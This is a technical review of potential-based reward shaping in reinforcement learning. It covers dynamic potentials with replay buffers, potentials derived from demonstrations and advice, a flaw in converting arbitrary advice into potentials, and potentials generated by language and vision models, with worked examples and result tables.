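DQN, DDPG and many other algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the potential has changed since the agent stored a transition, the program has to decide which version to use. Suppose a stored move went from a state with potential 0.2 to one with 0.5, and both potentials have since risen by 0.4. With γ = 0.9, there are three possible shaping rewards:

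| Treatment of the stored move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Keep both old potentials | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Refresh only the potential of the next state | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.61 |
| Refresh both potentials | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.21 |

Bahrpeyma shows that refreshing only one term invalidates the proof. In this example, it gives a reward 0.40 higher than the current potential would. If every stored move had this surplus, looping forever would be overvalued by 4, so the learner could come to prefer a loop to a goal worth 1.

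Keeping both old potentials preserves the reward the agent actually received, and the terms still cancel along the original path. Chen and colleagues store their shaped rewards this way. But a random sample from the buffer mixes moves from many versions of the potential instead of following one path, so the estimates for two actions in the same state can contain different potentials, as in the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8.

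Recomputing both potential terms with the current potential function gives ordinary static shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues recompute their shaping rewards this way, as does the vision-model system in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Each version of the potential preserves the best policy, but each revision changes the correct Q-values. When the potential of a state rises by 0.4, the correct Q-values of all its actions fall by 0.4, and the network has to relearn them. The 2012 theorem concerns how policies compare and does not establish whether a learner can keep up with these changes.

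A developer can limit the difficulty by revising the potential only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time, but this discards experience. The potential must then stay fixed during all updates between revisions, including those that add up rewards over several steps. Revising the potential more slowly also reduces the mismatch. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience, avoid the storage problem, but their correct values still change with each revision.

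### Potentials that depend on the learner

The rule that shaping lowers all Q-values in a state by Φ(s) assumes that each state has a single potential. For the rule to hold when the potential follows a fixed schedule, the state has to include the time. If the potential depends on how often the agent has visited each place, the state has to include the visit counts. If it is computed from the agent's own network, the state has to include all the network's parameters.

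In this last case, a state that includes everything the potential depends on must describe both the environment and the learner. Bahrpeyma warns that a proof about the best policy for this combined process does not show that shaping preserves the best policy for the original task. With matched versions, the shaping rewards still telescope along every path, but the learner stores values only for the original states, and the amount that shaping subtracts from those values keeps changing.

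A guarantee for the original task must therefore also show that learning converges. Adamczyk and colleagues prove this for tabular learning with small values of η. Bahrpeyma also describes a result by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) for potentials that stay within fixed bounds and never fall during training. The rises in such a potential must eventually become small, so for any chosen margin, its influence eventually becomes too weak to keep the policy further than that from the optimum. The off-plan values in Grześ's flag maze are bounded and never fall, but an agent's value estimates can fall.

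## Potentials built from demonstrations and advice

Showing or telling an agent what to do is often easier than saying how promising each state is. Demonstrations and advice are mostly about actions, so methods that turn them into potentials usually define Φ(s, a) over state-action pairs. As with look-ahead advice, the agent must then add Φ(s, a) back to its learned values whenever it chooses an action.

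### Similarity to a demonstration

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, give a state-action pair a high potential if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state. They rescale every state variable to lie between 0 and 1 and set

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−|s − s_d|² / 2σ),

where the maximum runs over all demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator chose action a, |s − s_d| is the distance between the two states, and the constant σ determines how far the influence of a sample reaches. The potential is 1 at a demonstrated pair and falls towards 0 with distance. An action that the demonstrator never took has potential 0 everywhere.

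One of the test tasks was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Suppose the state is only the pole's angle, with 0.5 for upright and higher numbers for leaning right. The demonstrator pushed right at 0.6 and left at 0.4, and σ is 0.2, as in the experiment. At an angle of 0.7, pushing right has a potential of exp(−0.01/0.4), or 0.975, and pushing left has exp(−0.09/0.4), or 0.80. At 0.3 the two values are swapped. Two samples therefore capture the rule "push towards the side the pole leans", and Brys and colleagues report that two are enough to demonstrate an optimal policy in this task.

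This potential is 1 at every demonstrated state-action pair, so it does not rise along the demonstrated path as a potential based on distance to the goal would. The shaping reward alone favours the wrong action, because an agent earns γ − 1 per step for following the path but γ for taking an action with potential 0 and then rejoining the path. Brys and colleagues therefore also start the Q-values at Φ(s, a), so that the agent prefers the demonstrated actions from the beginning.

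In the second task, a version of the video game Super Mario, they used only the initial values, which have no lasting effect on what the agent learns. In cart-pole they used both. Their description of the algorithm omits adding the potential back when the agent chooses an action. Without that step, a demonstrated action is at a disadvantage of up to 1 against an undemonstrated one.

### Short, long and poor demonstrations

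In cart-pole, the demonstrations came from a near-optimal agent that made 5 per cent of its moves at random. A learner whose potential was built from a 128-step demonstration learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning with eligibility traces. It also beat Human-Agent Transfer (HAT), which trains a decision tree to predict the demonstrator's actions and gives those actions higher initial values, because 128 steps were too few to train a useful tree.

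The order was reversed with the longest demonstrations, which had up to 4,096 steps. A demonstration of that length contains about 200 random moves. In the example above, a single random push to the left at an angle of 0.71 raises the potential of pushing left at 0.7 to almost 1, above the 0.975 for the correct push. A decision tree smooths out such errors because it summarises all the samples, whereas the similarity potential uses each one separately.

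In Mario, each agent was given one run of the game by one of four demonstrators: a poorly trained agent that averaged 962 points, a hand-coded program that always moved right (1,250), a human (1,924) and a near-optimal agent (2,619). The similarity method matched or beat the alternatives with all four. The human scored far higher than the hand-coded program but played so inconsistently that a decision tree trained to copy the human did worse than one trained to copy the program. Brys and colleagues caution that the method needs tuning, since the developer has to choose σ, the scale of the potential, and whether to use the potential for shaping, initial values or both.

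### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) uses a variant that needs no model of the environment. This variant describes each state by features f₁, f₂, … and finds weights w₁, w₂, … for a reward R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …. Since the weights summarise all the demonstrations together, a single mistake in a demonstration should matter less.

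Their static version uses this reward as the potential, Φ(s) = R(s). Because this potential depends only on the state, the agent can choose actions as usual. They do not mention setting the potential to zero in terminal states, though this matters in Mario, where γ was 0.9 and both death and success end an episode. A dynamic version treats R as advice and uses a method from Harutyunyan and colleagues to convert it into a changing potential over states and actions.

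Suay and colleagues tested both versions in a maze and in Mario, with ten human demonstrations for each. The maze agent lost 1 point per step and 10 for hitting a wall. The maze demonstrations took 328 to 353 steps, many more than the shortest route requires.

| Method | Maze: total reward in 150 episodes | Maze: episodes until better than the human | Mario: total points in 20,000 episodes | Mario: episodes until better than the human |
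|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −152,000 | 110 | 20.1 million | 11,000 |
| Static inferred reward | −94,000 | 90 | 22.3 million | 10,000 |
| Dynamic inferred reward | −114,000 | 115 | 25.7 million | 4,000 |
| Similarity | −160,000 | 136 | 22.3 million | 12,000 |
| HAT | −150,000 | 135 | 13.3 million | Never |

In the maze, the similarity agent started at the demonstrator's level, with a reward of −324 in its first episode, compared with −3,730 for the agent without demonstrations. But every step in the maze costs a point, so the values of the demonstrated actions fell as the agent used them, until untried actions seemed better. The agent then explored the maze anyway, and its total reward was slightly worse than without demonstrations. The agent with the static inferred reward had the worst first episode, at −7,973, but learned fastest.

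The maze agents improved on poor demonstrations. All five methods ended with average rewards between −166 and −268, compared with −327.5 for the human, and their final differences were not statistically significant. In Mario, longer demonstrations sped up learning with the dynamic version but did not noticeably change its final score.

*Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) had earlier compared the similarity potential with inverse reinforcement learning in cart-pole and two other small tasks. The similarity potential used local information efficiently, while the inferred reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

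### Generative models of imperfect demonstrations

A robot arm has many continuous variables, and its demonstrators may solve the same problem in different ways. For example, half may steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half right (+1). A common way of combining imitation with reinforcement learning penalises the squared difference between the agent's action and the demonstrated one. The average penalty is then smallest for action 0, which leads straight into the obstacle.

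Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, train a generative model on the demonstrations and derive the potential from it. Their first version uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each region of states and actions. If p(s, a) is this density, the potential is

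Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε),

where c is a scale and ε a small constant. A density can have one peak for steering left and another for steering right, so the potential does not favour the average. The constant ε keeps the potential from falling to minus infinity where there are no demonstrations. With c = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, for example, the lowest possible potential is about −13.8. The second version uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations of the data and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. The discriminator's score for a state-action pair, times c, is the potential.

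Wu and colleagues state that the agent must choose the action that maximises the sum of the learned value and Φ(s, a). They fix the potential before reinforcement learning starts. They report that suboptimal and noisy demonstrations did not bias the final policy in simulations or on a real robot arm. In theory, such demonstrations do not bias the final policy as long as the learned values are accurate and the agent finds the action with the highest sum, which is harder when actions are continuous than when there are only a few to compare.

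A high density means that the demonstrator was often in a situation, but that situation may not be valuable. If the demonstrator hesitated in front of the obstacle, the recordings contain many samples from there, so the potential there is high. The guarantee still holds despite such errors, but they can slow training.

### Turning any advice into a potential

Suppose a developer wants to encourage one action in one state. The developer gives that state-action pair a potential of 1 and leaves all others at 0. Without discounting, the shaping reward for taking the action is 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent is penalized for doing what the developer wants. To avoid this, the developer would have to raise the potentials of the pairs that follow, which requires knowing where the action leads.

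Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed that the developer write the advice as a reward instead, in any form, and let a program find the matching potential. If A(s, a) is the advice reward, the program learns a second value function from its negative, −A(s, a), while the agent is learning the task. After each step it updates

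Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

where β is a learning rate and a′ is the agent's next action. The successive estimates serve as a dynamic potential, so the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).

The negative sign makes the shaping reward match the advice. Once the estimates have settled, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, and rearranging this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

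For example, if the advice gives a reward of 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.9, Φ settles at −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. Φ has to be learned faster than the agent's Q-values for the estimates to settle while the policy is still changing.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also concluded that if Φ starts at zero, the agent can choose actions from its learned values as usual. A developer could then write any advice and keep the guarantee.

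The first test of the method used a 20 × 20 grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and the advice added 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this advice as a plain extra reward got worse with training because it found loops that let it keep collecting the extra reward. The agent with the converted advice learned significantly faster than one without advice. Each result is an average over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

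In cart-pole, the advice gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing towards the side the pole was leaning to. The table shows the average number of steps before the pole fell, out of a maximum of 10,000, first with the best γ for each method and then with γ = 0.8 for all.

| Extra reward | Best γ | Steps with best γ | Steps with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 6,821 | 3,405 |
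| Advice used as the potential, Φ = A | 0.99 | 3,963 | 66 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 8,292 | 2,118 |
| Converted advice | 0.4 | 9,181 | 5,228 |

The converted advice did best in both comparisons. However, this task could hardly reveal a change in the optimal policy, because an agent that endlessly collects the advice reward also keeps the pole up. With γ = 0.4, a reward five steps away is discounted to about 1 per cent of its value, so the agent was mostly following the immediate shaping reward.

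The grid result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Once Φ has settled, the shaping reward equals the advice, so the agent with converted advice receives the same rewards as the agent that looped. Moving right and back left forever earns 1 on every second step, which gives a discounted return of about 50 with the γ of 0.99 used there. Going straight to the goal gives less than 35, even with the advice collected on the way. Given enough training, the agent with converted advice should therefore learn to loop too, unless something corrects for the advice when the agent chooses its actions.

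### The faulty step

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the method does not preserve the optimal policy. Anna Harutyunyan, who led the original work, is a co-author.

The original derivation sums the shaping rewards along a path that starts with state s and action a at step 0. The terms cancel correctly and leave −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential before any learning. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the learned values are Q∗(s, a) − Φ₀(s, a). If Φ₀ = 0, these would be the correct values for the task.

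But the agent visits the same state and action again and again, and step 0 happens only once. For a path that starts at step t, the remaining term is −Φₜ(s, a), so the values the agent is learning are

Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

By then Φₜ is no longer zero, because the program has been learning it from the advice.

For example, suppose a room has two exits. The left exit gives a reward of 1, the right exit gives 0.8, and bad advice gives 0.5 for taking the right exit. Both exits end the episode, so the potential afterwards is 0 and the shaping reward for the right exit is −Φₜ(right). With β = 0.5, the rewards change as follows.

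| Attempt at the right exit | Φₜ(right) | Shaping reward | Task reward plus shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Third | −0.375 | 0.375 | 1.175 |
| After many | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The first attempt agrees with the original derivation. From the second attempt on, the right exit gives more reward than the left one, and an agent that maximises its learned values will come to prefer it. If the agent adds Φₜ(right) back, the final value is again 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the agent chooses the left exit.

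### The counterexample

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and γ is 0.3. A bad adviser gives a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal.

Once the shaping reward equals the advice, entering the goal from the neighbouring cell is worth 1. Stepping away and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. Even with a discount factor as low as 0.3, the best policy for the shaped reward never enters the goal.

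In the experiment, whose results were averaged over 50 runs, the agent with converted advice did not converge to the optimal policy. Agents that began with 30 or 50 per cent random moves instead of 10 did not find it either, so too little exploration was not the cause. When the agent added Φₜ(s, a) to its learned values before choosing an action, it learned the shortest route despite the bad advice.

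### Why the correction removes the benefit

Behboudian and colleagues then gave the corrected agent good advice, in the form of a reward of 1 for moves towards the goal. The agent still found the optimal policy, but it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

The cause is the negative sign in the conversion. Good advice makes Φ negative for the recommended actions, so adding Φ back counts against them. The shaping reward should offset this, but the agent received some of it earlier, when Φ was closer to zero. For example, if good advice gives an action a reward of 0.5, the task has given no reward yet, the next state-action pair has potential 0 and both learning rates are 0.5, then after the first attempt the learned value is still 0 but Φ has fallen to −0.25. The corrected score is −0.25, so the agent prefers any action it has not tried. After four attempts the score is still −0.125,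 and in the long run it rises only to 0, where the advice has no influence.

Wu and colleagues' fixed potentials avoid this problem. They are high for the demonstrated actions, so adding them back favours those actions from the start.

### Why the error was easy to miss

The shaping reward had the right form, a discounted difference of potentials with correctly matched versions, and it telescoped along every path. With a dynamic potential over states, the remaining term can be Φ₀(s) or Φₜ(s) because either is the same for every action. With a fixed potential over states and actions, Φ₀ and Φₜ are identical. The time index matters only when the potential both changes and depends on the action. For that case, the original derivation carried over the correction for actions with Φ₀ instead of Φₜ. Since the potential started at zero, the correction seemed unnecessary.

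The original experiments used only helpful advice, so they could not expose the error. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the grid and cart-pole experiments with the same kind of advice and also found that the method sped up learning.

Suay and colleagues had meanwhile used the same conversion in their dynamic version, which earned the most points in Mario, and assumed that it preserved the optimal policy. Their measurements of its fast learning are still valid, but there is no proof that an agent using this version will eventually learn the task even from suboptimal demonstrations, as they claimed.

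### Advice that fades out

The alternative that Behboudian and colleagues propose, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only, while a second value function Φ accumulates the advice. In the notation of a thesis with the same title by Behboudian (2020), where Φ keeps the original sign of the advice, the agent chooses the action with the highest

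Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, so the advice fades out over C episodes. After that, the agent learns without the advice.

In the room with two exits, accurate estimates would give the right exit a score of 0.8 + 0.5ξ and the left exit a score of 1. The right exit, which the bad advice favors, scores higher as long as ξ is above 0.4. ξ takes about 30 episodes to fall to 0.4 with C = 50, and about three with C = 5.

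On the 2 × 2 grid, the PIES agent found the optimal policy despite the bad advice, and with good advice it learned slightly faster than the agent without advice. The gains were clearer on the 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole, where PIES also beat the corrected conversion. But Behboudian and colleagues selected the best C for each case, which on the small grid was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A developer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

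*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping* takes up this weakness.

This 2023 paper notes that an agent with a fixed schedule may waste computation and experience on bad advice and underuse good advice. Wu and colleagues object similarly to methods that gradually forget their demonstrations, because the developer must also choose the speed of forgetting.

PIES also lacks some advantages of a potential over states. Like look-ahead advice, it requires access to the part of the program that selects actions. While ξ is above zero, the advice can keep the agent on a worse policy, even if its Q-values are accurate. The guarantee applies only after the advice has faded, and it still requires the learning algorithm's usual convergence conditions, including enough exploration. An agent that has not found the task reward by then must keep searching without help. Fading can also undo progress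 in harder tasks, as the fading exploration bonus did in Montezuma's Revenge.

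## Potentials generated by language and vision models

Pretrained language and vision models contain general knowledge about keys, doors, kitchens and most other things that appear in a task. A developer can have the model write the extra reward directly, or have it supply only a potential function, which ordinary code then turns into shaping reward. The 1999 theorem covers only shaping reward derived from a potential.

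### Generated reward code

Two systems from 2023, Eureka and Text2Reward, take the first approach. In Eureka, a language model writes reward functions, and the system searches through hundreds of them by training agents in parallel simulations. Text2Reward generates reward code from a description of the task and a compact representation of the environment. Bahrpeyma notes that neither comes with a proof that its rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Both revise their rewards based on the performance of trained agents, so they can detect a harmful reward only after an agent has trained on it.

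*When LLM Reward Design Fails* shows what can go wrong without such a search. In one of its grid worlds, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a function that gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5 per cent of episodes. If two thirds of its steps go forward and γ is 0.99, circling forever earns a discounted return of 0.02 × ⅔ / 0.01, or about 1.3, while the task gives a reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal.

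Other functions for the same task worked very well. Over ten runs, agents with generated rewards succeeded in 58.3 per cent of episodes on average, against 2.3 per cent for agents without extra reward, but the standard deviation was 47 percentage points. In a further experiment with five generated functions and five random seeds for each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation. In a simpler grid world with lava, the generated rewards lowered average success from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent.

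Newer models and fuller instructions improve the results. Given a complete description of the programming interface, Claude Opus 5 wrote functions that brought the success rate to 91.1 per cent in the key-and-door task and 84.2 per cent in a second task. After the model revised its functions using data from short training runs, the success rate was 99.9 per cent in both. However, across three models and two tasks, none of the gains from revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

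If the model had written a potential instead, the agent could not have gained reward by walking in circles. The model would return one number for each state, and fixed code would compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and set the potential of terminal states to zero. The model's mistakes would then affect only Φ, and the theorem holds even when Φ is wrong.

### Translating the task into text

A language model can judge a situation only if it is described in words. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri and colleagues described small grid worlds row by row ("agent wall goal", for example) and asked language models for a list of moves. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B in three grid worlds, and only two of the twelve combinations produced a valid plan. The number rose to eight when they added a verifier, a program that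 checks moves against the rules of the grid and flags impossible ones for the model.

For longer tasks, they described the possible actions in PDDL, a planning language similar to STRIPS, and asked models for a sequence of subgoals, such as getting a key and opening a door. Claude Haiku wrote complete plans for all three tasks. The verifier sometimes worsened the results on these tasks. In a household task, it reduced the share of subgoals Haiku's plans reached from 100 to 47 per cent, perhaps because it required the model to plan one step at a time.

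The potential is the number of the plan's subgoals that the agent has completed. Q-learning agents learned much faster with complete plans. Even a plan with only one of the four or five subgoals helped, whereas incomplete lists of moves had not.

The published formula for these subgoal potentials is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which omits the discount factor although the agents discounted by 0.99, so the policy-invariance theorem does not cover it. Each subgoal brings a one-time bonus of 1, as much as the goal itself, and waiting afterwards incurs no shaping penalty. The error probably does little harm in these tasks, because the agent needs every subgoal to reach the goal, but it could still favour a slower route that reaches the first subgoals sooner.

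The method takes considerable manual work. Someone has to provide the text version of the grid or the PDDL files, a function that determines which facts hold in each state, and the verifier, if there is one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, spread this effort over many tasks in the same environment. An agent first explores without a task, and a captioning program turns samples of its experience into text. A language model, usually GPT-4, then assesses the samples without knowing which task will follow. Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of turning its answers into a potential:

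- **Code.** The model writes a Python function that computes the potential, and revises it over 20 rounds after seeing the numbers it gives for sample episodes.
- **Preferences.** The model chooses the better of two five-step excerpts, and a neural network learns potentials that explain these choices.
- **Goals.** The model suggests goals that the agent could pursue in each sample. During training, the program looks up the goals for the three samples most similar to the agent's recent history. The potential is the highest similarity between the text of the current situation and any of these goals.

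All three versions need captions for the samples, but only the version with goals also needs them during training. That version took 25 hours to train on one task, while the others took less than 7. Zhang and colleagues took their captioning programs from earlier projects, so a developer with a new environment might have to write one. The version with code cannot read images, so the researchers did not test it in Crafter, a survival game that gives the agent images.

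In grid worlds 20 to 30 cells wide, agents with any of the three potentials generally learned faster than agents with exploration bonuses, even when the target was a type of object or a colour absent from the samples. The small model Llama 2 7B could not write valid code, but its preferences and goals were only slightly less useful than those of the GPT models.

The potentials from code and preferences depend on the agent's current state and its recent observations and actions. The shaping rewards still telescope if the program computes one potential for each time step and uses that value in both terms. But the agent's network receives only the current observation, which causes the same difficulty as a reward machine whose state the agent cannot observe. Zhang and colleagues also derive the guarantee for episodes that never end and do not set the final potential to zero, although their grid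 tasks end when the agent succeeds.

### Comparing images

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko avoid the translation by using images of the environment. The developer writes only a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." The agents control simulated robot arms, and the program builds the potential while they learn:

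1. Every 4,000 training steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience.
2. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, receives each pair together with the goal. It describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
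3. A neural network learns a score r for each image from these answers.
4. The program converts the scores into potentials.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of deriving scores from comparisons. It gives the probability that image i is better than image j as

P(i better than j) = exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))].

Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the observed answers. Scores of 1 and −1, for example, give the first image a 0.88 probability of being better.

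The potential is Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s))), or 0 if s is a terminal state. The sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−r(s))) maps any score r(s) to a number between 0 and 1, and the factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. Scores of 1 and −1 give potentials of 0.66 and 0.24, so with γ = 0.99, moving from the worse state to the better one earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.41.

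The Bradley-Terry fit depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 3 fit the same answers equally well, but they give potentials of 0.89 and 0.86, so the same move earns only about 0.03. This does not affect the guarantee, but the strength of the guidance depends partly on the overall level of the scores.

Setting the potential of terminal states to zero should never be necessary in the test tasks, because episodes always last 500 or 280 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the object is in its goal position. A learner that bootstraps at these time limits should keep the ordinary potential there.

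### How accurate the labels were

Müller and Kudenko used small models that run on a single graphics processor: Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for the first four tasks in the table and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for three tasks in a simulated kitchen. To measure accuracy, they took 100 images per task from successful episodes and tested every pair in both orders. Always choosing the first image would be 49.5 per cent accurate.

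| Task | Correct labels | Second image chosen | Learning with the potential, compared with task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% | Slightly better |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% | Slightly better |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% | Faster |
| Turn on the stove light | 60.4% | 56% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | 41% | Faster |
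| Open the microwave | 75.3% | 40% | Faster |

Many runs with only the task reward never reached the goal. Agents that also used the potential quickly approached the best policy in the window and button tasks, and in the button task they did so sooner than agents with a reward designed by hand for the task. Progress in the kitchen was slower and less reliable despite the more accurate labels, because the robot there has more joints to control and more objects around it.

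Since every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased model would choose the second image half the time, but Ovis2 chose it in 81 to 94 per cent of cases. In the window task, according to the published counts, it chose the first image only 639 times in 10,000. Preferring the same image in both orders means choosing the first position once, so the model can have done this for at most 639 of the 4,950 different pairs. For the remaining pairs, it chose the same position both times, so exactly half of its labels were correct. Its overall accuracy of 54.7 per cent is therefore possible only if at least nine in ten of its consistent preferences were right.

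The program draws pairs in random order, so the bias adds noise to the labels without systematically favouring particular images. A developer could remove most of this noise by asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers, but this would discard about 87 per cent of the pairs in the window task. Accuracy during training may also differ from the figures in the table, because an agent that is still learning produces different images from those in successful episodes.

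### The same scores as reward

RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, also learns scores from a vision model's preferences but uses them directly as reward. For comparison, Müller and Kudenko added these scores to the task reward. This worked about as well as the potential in the window and microwave tasks, but in the button, burner and light tasks it kept agents from learning good policies.

For example, suppose the scores are 0.9 in the agent's current position, 0.1 in each of the next twenty steps on the way to the goal, and 0 at the goal itself. The task pays 1 for every step at the goal, and γ is 0.99. If the scores are added to the task's rewards, staying put forever is worth 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, while going to the goal and remaining there is worth only about 84, so the best policy is to stay put. If the scores are used as potentials instead, shaping lowers the value of both options by 0.9, which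 makes going to the goal worth about 81 and staying put worth −0.9.

### The test with reversed labels

To vary label accuracy directly, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision model with a program that used the true positions of the gripper and the door, then flipped a chosen share of its labels at random. They ran the door task 20 times for each setting. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear gains at 60 per cent accuracy and above.

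At zero accuracy, every label was wrong, so the potential rose as the agent moved away from the goal. These agents still learned the task, which is consistent with the theorem. They tended to do worse than agents without shaping at first, but later did better. The theorem does not cover learning speed, so it does not explain this advantage. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may make exploration more efficient, but they did not test this.

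The agents with shaping also had a smaller replay buffer than those without it, 200,000 transitions instead of 1,000,000. A smaller buffer discards old experience sooner, which may help or hurt. A run with a constant potential and the smaller buffer would show whether the reversed labels contributed anything. Without that run, the size of the benefit from correct labels is also somewhat uncertain, because it comes from the same comparison.

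### Revising the potential

After each round of labels, the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer. Müller and Kudenko use the 2012 theorem for changing potentials to argue that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma objects that they do not specify whether the program updates the potentials of both states in a stored move or only that of the next state, and that updating only the next state's would invalidate the proof.

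The more natural reading is that both are refreshed, but even then the 2012 theorem does not show that the learner can keep up with the revisions. Bahrpeyma therefore records the guarantee as claimed but unverified.

The revisions continue to the end of training, with about 250 in a million steps. If they stopped, the 1999 theorem would apply from then on. Later revisions are probably smaller, since 20 new labels matter less once thousands have accumulated. Müller and Kudenko say that the frequent revisions may hinder convergence.

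### Scoring progress on subgoals

A language model can also estimate progress directly. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, start with a plan. A language model receives the task and a text description of the starting state, and writes a list of subgoals. The agent works on one subgoal at a time. After each move, the language model rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant, and the shaping reward is

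γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

Hounwanou and colleagues state that this shaping preserves the best policies for any bounded Φ, however wrong the scores are. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar proof for a task whose only reward is a bonus for success. Both arguments follow the one from 1999, and the guarantee holds only if the program computes the shaping reward that the proof requires.

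In our own check, we found that Hounwanou and colleagues' proof does not match their algorithm when the agent completes a subgoal. The proof treats the pair (s, g) as the state. If the agent completes g on arriving in s′, the next subgoal g′ replaces it and the new state is (s′, g′). The theorem then requires a shaping reward of γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), but the published formula uses g in both terms. The algorithm does the same, because it computes the reward before it checks whether the subgoal is complete.

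As a result, the terms for s′ do not cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s′, g). The next move subtracts Φ(s′, g′), which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′, g′). Every switch from g to g′ therefore leaves

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)].

This amount is usually positive, because the agent has just completed g and has barely started on g′. If the scores are 1 for g and 0.2 for g′, and γ = 0.9, the amount is 0.72. The agent receives this bonus for each completed subgoal, and later shaping rewards never cancel it.

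Such bonuses can change the best policy. Suppose the agent is one step from an exit that gives a reward of 1, and one step from a wall in the opposite direction. The plan is "go to the wall, then go to the exit". The score for the first subgoal is 1 at the wall and 0 elsewhere. For simplicity, the score for the second is always 0.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Published formula | Formula with the new subgoal in the first term |
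|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| To the wall, back and out | 0.81 | 1.71 | 0.81 |

The agent does better under the published formula if it goes to the wall first. Such unnecessary subgoals are common in the plans. Hounwanou and colleagues had the language model Qwen 2.5 14B plan 20 grid tasks and compared its plans with handwritten ones. The model's plans averaged eight subgoals, about five of which, such as "Turn left to face the wall", matched nothing in the handwritten plans.

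The program can also write a new plan at regular intervals or when the agent fails to complete a subgoal in time. Each change of subgoal leaves some more shaping reward uncancelled, so an agent may even gain reward by getting stuck.

To correct this, the program should first determine the new subgoal and then compute γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). It should also store each score and reuse it when the agent leaves the state, because a language model may return a different score if queried again. The agent already receives the current subgoal as an input, so it can learn a separate value for each pair of state and subgoal.

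### The potential of the final state

The proof has a second gap because it assumes that the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, which happens only in episodes that never end. In episodes that do end, the term is zero only if the terminal state has zero potential, and the paper does not require this.

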